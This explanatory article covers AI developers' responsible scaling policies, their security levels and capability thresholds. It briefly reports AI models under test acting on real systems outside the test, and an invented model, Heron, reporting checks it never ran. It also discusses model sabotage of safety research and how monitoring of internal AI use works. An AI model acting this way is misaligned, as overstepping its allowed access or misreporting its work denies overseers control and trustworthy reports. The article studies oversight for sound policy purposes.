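# Responsible scaling policies that commit to protective measures before a capability threshold is reached

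## What such a policy says and where the idea came from

In a responsible scaling policy, a company that develops advanced AI models publishes the precautions it takes now and the level of model ability at which they would no longer be enough. "Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable, through larger training runs or better tools and training methods. A very short policy might read: "We keep our models on servers that ordinary criminals cannot break into, and we train them to refuse requests for help with weapons. These precautions are enough as long as none of our models could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Before we have a model that could, we would have to do more."

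Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and most of its large competitors have since published their own. In the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its precautions fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

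All of these documents use a few common terms. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up after training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's rules. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which current precautions are no longer enough. In the short policy above, the threshold is the ability to guide an untrained person.

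The protective measures come in four kinds. Security measures stop outsiders and insiders from stealing the weights or other secrets. Internal controls are rules and checks on who may use, change or copy a model inside the company, and they must constrain the models themselves as well as staff. Alignment practices are training and testing meant to ensure, and to show, that a model does not pursue harmful aims of its own. Safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block requests about weapons, keep users from doing harm with a model that otherwise works as intended.

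### Christiano's minimum

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano did much of the early design work on these policies. He described the two-part version in an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the models of the day did not call for great caution, because a failure to control GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do real harm but little of it catastrophic. He thought the most important thing for a developer was to check that the risk was this low, notice when it no longer was, and have a reasonable plan for that moment.

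Christiano concluded from this that a developer's policy should name the threats that concern the developer, the capabilities it measures, the test results that would suggest a threat is real, and the action it would take on seeing them. If the developer could not take that action, for instance because it had promised to secure the weights and was unable to, it would pause until it could.

Christiano gave the shorter version in response to an objection from Patel, who asked what would happen if a company announced that it was pausing because its new model could help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. The Chinese government might conclude only that there was something worth stealing. Christiano answered that the handling of weights has to become much more secure well before a leak would be catastrophic. He also doubted that a company needed to announce what it had built. It could describe only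 its current practices and the capabilities its models do not have. At a minimum, he said, a developer uses the policy to describe what it does about security, internal controls or alignment, and then says, "Here's a level of capability at which we'd have to do more."

So Christiano's minimum requires a company to disclose very little about its newest model, only that the model falls short of the stated level.

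Christiano said that a developer may raise the capability level in its policy, along with its protective measures, before its models reach the old level. He thought a company could declare itself ready for a model with extreme capabilities "prior to actually having such a model at hand", as long as it is prepared to move its measures to that standard. For example, a company's measures may be adequate for models that cannot help a novice make a known pathogen. While its best model still lacks that ability, the company installs and tests better security and filters. It then publishes a new policy with a higher threshold, such as the ability to help an expert design a new pathogen. When the company later has a model that can help the novice, it has not crossed its own threshold and has no emergency to announce.

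The phrase "prepared to move" could mean that the stronger measures already work when the company publishes the higher level, or only that the company could bring them in by the time it needs them. Christiano's remark that the level and the measures should both go up before models reach the old level fits the first, stricter reading better. The difference matters because a company can rewrite a threshold much faster than it can improve its security. Whether either kind of preparation justifies going ahead is a separate question.

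### The five components

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* gives the fuller account. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published it on 26 September 2023 under its earlier name, ARC Evals, and credited Christiano with much of the content and design. It defined a responsible scaling policy as one that specifies both the level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those measures improve. Christiano's minimum also includes a level at which the developer must do more, but it has no rule for stopping.

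METR then listed five components that a good policy should have. Christiano's minimum supplies some of them.

| Component | What METR asks of the developer | What the minimal statement supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which specific observations would indicate that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe? | A level of capability, but no test result that would show a model has reached it |
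| Protections | Which of the current measures are necessary to contain catastrophic risk? | A description of current measures, though not of which ones are essential |
| Evaluation | What procedures will catch early warning signs promptly? | Nothing |
| Response | If a model passes the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, will the developer pause and handle the model with enough caution? | An acknowledgement that it would have to do more |
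| Accountability | How can others verify that the developer keeps to the policy, criticise it, and see that changes are neither rushed nor hidden? | Nothing beyond the published text |

The missing evaluation procedure is probably the most serious gap. A developer can state in good faith that its measures are adequate up to some level and then unknowingly pass that level because nobody ran the right test. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) asked developers to go beyond the minimum and give specific conditions under which they would have to pause development, along with concrete procedures for measuring dangerous capabilities. He also wanted security audits, and better oversight of policy changes than approval by the company's own board.

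METR's bioweapons example shows how limits, protections and response work together. Suppose a language model could give a would-be terrorist detailed guidance on biology protocols. Its developer would have to ensure that no user inside or outside the company could get this help, and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If its security was inadequate, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. If it met both requirements, it could continue to offer the model, which would probably also be useful for medical research.

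Some abilities would require far more than this. METR thought that if a model could automate AI research, adequate protection might depend on advances in basic science that nobody could schedule, and a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely until they came. METR also allowed for an escape clause. A developer that had exhausted other ways to prevent unacceptable risk from its competitors might continue scaling, provided it told its employees, board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe.

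METR hoped that the idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought worries about its dangers were premature, because development would stop if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue if they did not. The argument depends on the accuracy of the tests. METR conceded that the science was very new and that there was no assurance anyone could build tests that reliably detected early warning signs without constantly producing false alarms.

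Neither METR nor Christiano offered voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. METR edited its post in October 2023 to make this clearer, after some readers worried that it would give the opposite impression. Christiano thought that a very good policy, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold. A commenter on his post found this wild, since even very good policies would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most, and alignment might be hard enough to require a much longer one. Christiano replied that he was imagining international regulation as well, and that very good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely hard. The tenfold figure is therefore a guess about a world with strong regulation, and is little guide to what one company's policy can do. He also had doubts about the name, because a private company that causes a 1% risk of human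 extinction is not obviously "responsible" and the word might give a false sense of security.

### The first policies and their spread

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post appeared. Anthropic (2023) described it as in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. The company sorted protective measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 measures applied to the company's models at the time. ASL-3 measures would be required for models that showed low-level autonomous capabilities or substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks.

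Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as one of "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. For the next level, ASL-3, Anthropic said it was still preparing the measures, which were meant to make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and to ensure that states could do so only at significant expense. It left ASL-4 undefined on purpose and promised to define it before training any model that needed ASL-3.

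Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not comply with the measures for the relevant level. This promise drew more attention than any other part of the policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described it as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still pairs capability thresholds with protective measures, but it separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises delay only in certain competitive situations.

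OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company would deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. OpenAI also committed to forecasting how risks would develop, to have "lead times on safety and security measures". This gave a team the task of acting on Christiano's point about preparation. Google DeepMind's framework came in May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced a set of "critical capability levels" and tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reached one. They wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of models at the time, and that the framework was meant to help the company prepare for them.

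At a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted one by 2026. Companies use different names for these policies, and METR now uses "frontier AI safety policies" as the general term.

The policies also vary in content, and some lack even capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared all twelve and found thresholds in nine. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none, so they described what the companies did but not when those measures would stop being enough. Eleven of the twelve covered the security of model weights. Only eight contained conditions for halting development, and Anthropic's was counted among them based on a version it has since replaced.

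Lawmakers have taken up part of the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to Christiano's formulation. According to METR, companies that sign it commit to defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

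## How to describe the protective measures in use now

The first half of Christiano's minimal policy describes what a developer does today about security, internal controls and alignment. A company can easily write this half without committing to anything. For example, no discovery about its servers or staff would disprove the sentence "We protect our models with industry-leading security." By contrast, an auditor could check "Nobody can copy the weights of our largest model without a second employee's approval" against the access records, and a single unapproved copy would refute it.

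A useful test for each sentence is to ask what an outsider would have to find to prove it false. If there is no clear answer, the sentence usually leaves out whom the measure should stop, which models and workplaces it covers, the date when the description was true, or how the company knows the measure works.

### Security

Security is the easiest of the three to describe well because specialists already share a vocabulary for it, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should stop.

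| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Strict limits on access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
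| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote that a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but that a system at the fifth, SL5, could only "plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND also found that SL5 was not possible at the time. Some of the necessary technology did not exist, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

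A developer that announces only its security level tells outsiders less than it seems to. RAND offered its lists of measures as guidance, not as a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest ones. Two competent auditors could therefore inspect the same company and disagree about whether it had reached SL4. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. If a company has excellent software defences but has forgotten a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, the weights are only as secure as that server.

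Companies rarely say which level they have reached. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a non-profit effort to make SL5 achievable, estimated in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while a few might have started on SL4. She added that none of this was public.

Her group, the SL5 Task Force, has since published a first draft of what the top level would involve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, in enclaves that each sit inside a single building, and physically limit how much data can leave. They aim to make this possible by 2028 or 2029, but they do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help,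 or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against such an attacker. No developer can credibly claim SL5 today, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND researcher Sella Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach it.

SL4 is the nearer goal. Anthropic says the whole industry would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can dramatically accelerate research, but it does not promise to reach that level alone.

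Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, is the best place to find a real description of present security. Anthropic publishes these reports periodically to assess the dangers of its models and the measures in place. In this one, it listed ten notable controls against the theft of model weights. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access, only pre-approved software can run on employees' devices, and holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. These claims can be checked, since a privileged session that ran for two hours without a new login would disprove the last one.

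The report also named attackers that the company did not claim to stop, including state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and insiders with access to systems that process the weights. Despite the similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 is therefore not the same as RAND's SL3, which includes protection against insiders.

A list of controls still needs evidence that the controls work together, and the strongest evidence is an attempt to break in. RAND's measures for SL3 include attacks by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, and its measures for SL4 include repeated attempts to extract the weights. A developer can publish who made the attempt, how long they had, what access they started with and how far they got.

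A description of weight security does not cover the secret methods and know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extended the five-level approach to these secrets, which are harder to contain than weights because an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A developer that protects only its weights should state this in its description.

### A list of controls or an outcome

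Anthropic's February report combined a list of controls with a statement of which attackers they should stop. Many policies contain only one of these, and either alone has a weakness. RAND described the problem in general terms, saying that an organisation can follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one can distract it from what it needs.

Anthropic's early policy defined each AI Safety Level partly by specific lists of required controls. In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It specified which groups of attackers this meant and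 how the company would show that it met the standard, through threat modelling, recognised security frameworks and audits. Anthropic expected the work to occupy roughly 5–10% of employees.

Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, went further. According to an appendix in the current version, Anthropic found specific lists "overly rigid" for future capability levels. It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and the attackers that argument should address. It still uses the ASL labels, but only for measures it already has.

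The ASL-3 standard also shows how describing measures by their outcome can fail. Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying out the policy and later led its rewriting, has recalled that people understood "ASL-3 security" in two incompatible ways. Some believed the company was aiming to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, while others believed the standard did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky thought that stopping these insiders was unrealistic in the time available. He thought the company probably met the narrower standard even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems, one of the measures it had focused on.

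People who agreed on every fact about Anthropic's security could therefore have disagreed about whether the company met its own standard. The ambiguity also made it hard to set priorities, since the same project could be far too little or more than required, depending on how the standard was read. Anthropic removed part of the ambiguity in May 2025 by explicitly excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope.

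The exclusion raised the question of who counts as an insider. Version 2.2 included corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic would resist, and its models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, Habryka pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that an espionage team at one of these companies could reach the machines if a senior executive approved. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in all cloud environments. Karnofsky replied that the policy did not cover this threat, because he read "insiders" to include people at partner companies who had authorised access.

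Habryka had taken "insiders" to mean people who worked at Anthropic. On that reading the policy excluded perhaps 50 to 100 people, and he estimated that Karnofsky's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader, and Karnofsky said he was not sure why. Habryka thought a cloud company was unlikely to attempt the theft, but he was right to object to the wording, because a standard that excludes insiders should define who they are and give their approximate number.

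Anthropic's objection to lists of controls is a good one for future measures, because nobody can be sure which controls will matter for a model that does not exist yet. It is a much weaker objection to describing current measures, because the company knows which controls it has and can publish any changes. Under its current policy, Anthropic already promises either to keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or to report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next report.

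The description of present measures should state the intended outcome, including which attackers it covers and excludes, and then list the controls meant to produce it. Outsiders can check whether the listed controls are in place, but they need the stated outcome to judge whether those controls are enough, because a company can have every control it lists and still have its model weights stolen by a route that none of them covers.

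### Internal controls

Internal controls should prevent or expose misuse by people with authorized access, which security measures do little to stop. For example, an employee might remove a model's safeguards for personal use, or an executive might order staff to do so. Internal controls should also prevent or expose cases where a model working inside the company has more access than its task requires.

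A checkable description starts with access rights: how many people can use a version of the model without its usual restrictions, how many can change or copy the weights, and who grants these rights. It then covers separation of duties, which means that no one can both propose and approve the same sensitive action. Separation of duties also applies to changes in training code and data, so the description should specify which changes need review and whether the reviewer is independent of the author.

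Rules that bind the people in charge are the hardest to make credible. Anthropic recommends that developers of models able to automate research adopt an internal usage policy, with controls that prevent employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a description of Anthropic's current practice. A developer that claims to have such a policy should name the person who can refuse the chief executive's request and the body that is told of the refusal.

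Logging is easy to overstate, because a company can keep complete records that nobody reads. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models, while under test, had acted on real systems outside the test. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The company began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The statement "We log all tests" might have been true throughout, but a better description would also include who reviews the logs and how soon.

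Coverage is another common weakness. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic corrected an earlier report, disclosing that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on platforms used by outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. On the same platforms, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including one of the company's most capable. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only learned about it from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks. Reporting only the response time would have been accurate but very misleading.

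These gaps are a reason to state coverage as a share and list the exceptions. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted the company's acknowledgement that its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its leading models as agents. That is progress, but "most" could mean anything from 55% to 99%.

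As evidence, a developer can report the results of an exercise in which someone tries to gain access or change code without approval. Employees can also provide evidence, since they often notice before outsiders do when daily practice doesn't match a published rule. Anthropic shares the full text of its Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report possible breaches anonymously.

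### Alignment practices

Alignment practices should rule out, for example, a model that quietly sabotages research into its own safety. The evidence here is the weakest of the three, because nobody can yet confidently determine a model's aims from its weights the way an investigator can count the people with access to a server. Anthropic called alignment "unsettled science" in a report on the 2026 incidents.

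The statement "Our models are aligned with human values" therefore does not describe a practice. The developer can describe what it did: which models it tested, for what kinds of behaviour, who did the testing, whether they finished before staff began to use the model, and what they found. It should include unwelcome findings, and it can also say which models it did not test. In the February report's inventory of models, Anthropic described the observations on its main commercial models as "broadly (though not universally) reassuring". It listed two other categories as "Not evaluated": models that it or its customers had fine-tuned, and small models that it used for narrow purposes such as detecting misuse.

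The developer also needs reason to think that its tests would find a problem if there were one. One method is to train a model with a known fault, give it to testers who do not know what the fault is, and count how often they find it. The result is weak evidence of whether testers would find faults that nobody thought to plant, but others can try to reproduce it.

A good description also includes when the evidence will stop being good enough. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The first claim depends on the second, which becomes harder to defend as models become more capable. Two months later, in its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors that it thought posed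 no significant safety risk at that model's level but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". That statement comes close to Christiano's minimum, although it does not specify how much more capable the future models would have to be.

### An invented example

Larkfield AI is an invented developer with one advanced model, Heron. A weak version of its paragraph on present measures might read:

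> At Larkfield, we protect Heron with security equivalent to SL3, limit internal access to authorised personnel, and align our models with human values.

A strong version is longer and less flattering:

> This statement describes our measures on 1 December 2026 and covers every copy of Heron's weights. **Security.** We aim to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most of our own employees from stealing the weights. We do not claim to stop a state that targets us, the 31 employees who administer the servers that hold the weights, or the roughly 200 people at our cloud provider who can physically reach those servers. Two employees must approve any copy. In September an outside firm spent four weeks trying to steal the weights, starting with an ordinary employee's laptop and password. It reached our research network but not the weights. We closed the route it used on 9 October. **Internal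 controls.** Forty-six employees can use Heron without its misuse filters. Nobody, including our chief executive, can approve their own access or their own changes to training code. The head of security can refuse any request, and reports each refusal to the board. We log all use by employees, and a team outside the research department reviews every alert within two working days. We do not yet log use by contractors, who have access only to the filtered version. **Alignment.** Before employees began to use Heron, a team that had not trained it spent three weeks testing it for deception and sabotage. In 6 of 400 tasks, Heron reported checks that it had not carried out. We also gave the team four models with planted faults, and it found three. We have not tested the versions that customers adapt for their own use.

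The claim about SL3 is the only one in the weak version that can be checked, and the strong version shows that it is wrong. SL3, RAND's third security level, includes protection against insiders, but Larkfield does not claim to stop the 31 employees with the most access.

Someone could refute most of the claims in the strong version if they were false. An auditor could count the people with unfiltered access, and the outside firm could object if Larkfield had misreported its test. A contractor with an unfiltered account would know at once that the paragraph on internal controls was false. This doesn't prove that Larkfield's measures are good, but readers now know that the team misses one planted fault in four and can take into account that it may well miss a real one.

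Larkfield can write down the full details without publishing all of them. Its security staff might fairly object to publishing the strong version, because attackers would learn that nobody is logging the contractors. Anthropic allows itself to redact its Risk Reports for public safety, among other reasons, and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. Larkfield could likewise give the full text to its board and an outside reviewer, and tell the public that it has left out one gap in its logging.

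## How to choose the capability level that requires more

The second half of Christiano's minimum is the capability threshold, which a developer has to work out from the present protective measures. "We will do more when our models reach human-level intelligence" would be a poor threshold even if everyone agreed on when that had happened, because nobody can tell from it which measure would fail.

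To set the threshold, the developer picks a specific way harm could occur, identifies which current protective measure would fail first, states the capability that would make it fail, and names tests relevant to that capability.

Suppose a company lets its model write some of the code that trains the next model, and worries that the model might hide a change that weakens the next model's safety training. An engineer reviews every change before it takes effect. This review fails once the model can write harmful changes that the reviewers miss, so that ability is the threshold. To test for it, the company can instruct the model to hide flaws in 100 ordinary-looking changes and count how many the reviewers miss. A company with more careful reviewers could tolerate a more capable model before it needed further protective measures.

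Test conditions matter as much as test content. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic planned to test models without the safety training that makes them refuse dangerous requests, because refusals can hide an ability that an attacker could still bring out. For weapons, it compared what people with basic scientific training could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. The fixed date is important because if a company compares each model only with the one before it, every step may look small while the total help grows very large.

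### Ability, risk, compute and use

Most published thresholds describe an ability. Developers can test for abilities before release, and an ability usually indicates which protective measure has to improve. But abilities are only indirectly related to harm. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon is less dangerous if every supplier checks who is ordering the materials.

A developer could instead set the threshold by the estimated risk itself, as Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) recommended in *Responsible Scaling*. They looked at the limits that other industries place on accidents with at least 1,000 deaths, which ranged from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. They tentatively suggested placing the ASL-4 threshold somewhere in that range and the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower, in both cases counting the risk before safeguards.

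One objection to Anthropic's early idea of requiring ASL-4 once the risk of misuse through AI equalled the risk from other sources was that it tolerated too much added risk. Some research put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1% a year, so a model could have added almost another 1% a year without reaching the threshold. That is about a hundred times what even the most permissive industry limit allowed. A risk threshold makes this comparison possible, but nobody can reliably estimate how often a given model would contribute to a catastrophe. For now, risk estimates are more useful for deciding how cautious a capability threshold should be than for deciding whether a model has crossed it.

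Legislators have tended to set thresholds by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 covers models above 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute.

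Compute is a poor guide to capability, and it gets worse every year. In 2025 Anthropic roughly estimated that better algorithms multiplied the effect of a given amount of compute by 2.8 each year, and that improvements made after the main training run multiplied it by another 3. On those figures, a developer could match last year's model with about an eighth of the compute, so a fixed compute limit would miss increasingly capable models.

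Compute works better as a signal to run tests. Version 2.1 required a full assessment when a model was at least four times ahead of the last fully tested one in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. It also required one after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

How people use a model can matter as much as what it can do. The same model might be harmless as a chat assistant but dangerous if it works unsupervised on developing its successor. One advantage of a threshold based on use is that the developer can reduce a model's access if it has too much. But access tends to grow gradually as more teams connect the model to their systems, so someone has to keep track of it. Developers also know much less about how customers use a model than about how their own staff use it.

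### The wordings in use

Anthropic combines ability and use in the four thresholds of its current policy, version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain them and use them | Keep or improve its ASL-3 measures, including filters, vetting of users exempt from them, and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
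| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** a model can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply measures at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
| **Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings:** a company relies heavily on a model that has wide access and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, and its own monitoring, in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model will not commit such sabotage |
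| **Automated research:** models can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Fund ambitious security research; log and analyse all critical AI development; assess alignment systematically; publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Security close to SL4, controls that bind even the chief executive, and strong evidence that models have no dangerous goals |

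Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons shows how a good derivation can make a threshold more specific. Until May 2026, the threshold was a model that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but it did not specify what kind of help would count. Anthropic then identified the present obstacle, a shortage of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and set the threshold at the ability to remove that obstacle. It also lowered the level of damage to that of COVID-19 or worse.

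The measures attached to a threshold can change even when its wording barely changes. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against states. In version 3.4, security at roughly that level is only recommended for the industry.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. In biology, High means helping a novice create a known threat, while Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with a High capability. It also requires them during development for a model with a Critical capability, since such a model could do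 harm before its release.

Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its framework uses RAND's scale: about SL2 for a model that gives people with low or medium resources substantial help with biological and similar weapons, SL3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI. Google DeepMind also requires a reviewed argument for safety before release. A reader can easily see which measure should change and by how much, which is much harder with OpenAI's general requirement for sufficient safeguards.

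The three companies describe the biological danger from novices in similar terms, but their thresholds for AI research differ widely. Anthropic's threshold involves a doubling in the rate of progress, while one of OpenAI's tests for Critical involves a fivefold speed-up lasting several months.

### How the threshold for AI research changed

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research more than any of its other thresholds. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in version 2.1. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. A model would reach the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning two years of average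 progress in one year.

To calculate that average, Anthropic estimated three yearly gains for 2018 to 2024: 4.2× from more compute, 2.8× from better algorithms and 3× from improvements after training. Multiplied together, they come to about 35× a year. Two years at that rate would be 35 × 35, or 1,225×, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000×.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the test of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's work. The only remaining test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

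In April 2026, Anthropic replaced this with two alternative criteria. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was plausibly a major reason. In Anthropic's simple example of the doubling, compute and algorithms each improve by 3× in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81×. A gain of 18× would equal only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

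Anthropic added that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Extending its example shows why. Suppose that AI tools make researchers twice as productive and that algorithms therefore improve twice as fast, while the supply of computing power grows at its usual rate. The assumption about algorithms is generous, because researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

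| Case | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Combined yearly gain | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | Normal |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 times normal |
| Algorithms improve three times as fast | 3× | 27× | 81× | Twice normal |

In this example, progress in algorithms would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) contained evidence of a similar gap. In a survey of 16 technical staff, the median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, yet the company's best estimate was that its models had improved at a fairly steady rate for about a year. But Anthropic had low confidence in its measure of progress, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated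 answers from such surveys.

Another problem with the April wording was that it compared actual progress with what would have happened without significant help from AI. Suppose progress had been 9× a year and would have slowed to 3× as research became harder, but AI tools kept it at 9×. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, since two years at 3× make 9×, but nobody would observe any acceleration.

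Anthropic decided in July that this case should not count. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could". Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

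The July revision fits that purpose, but it also made the threshold harder to reach when Anthropic's models were approaching it. A company can have good reasons to correct a threshold late, but outsiders will find it hard to tell a correction from an excuse. Anthropic helped by publishing the change and its reasoning. Since April, the company has also counted a doubling that it only expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models.

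### When tests cannot settle the question

A threshold is most useful if tests can show which side of it a model is on. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were too weak to show that the risk was high.

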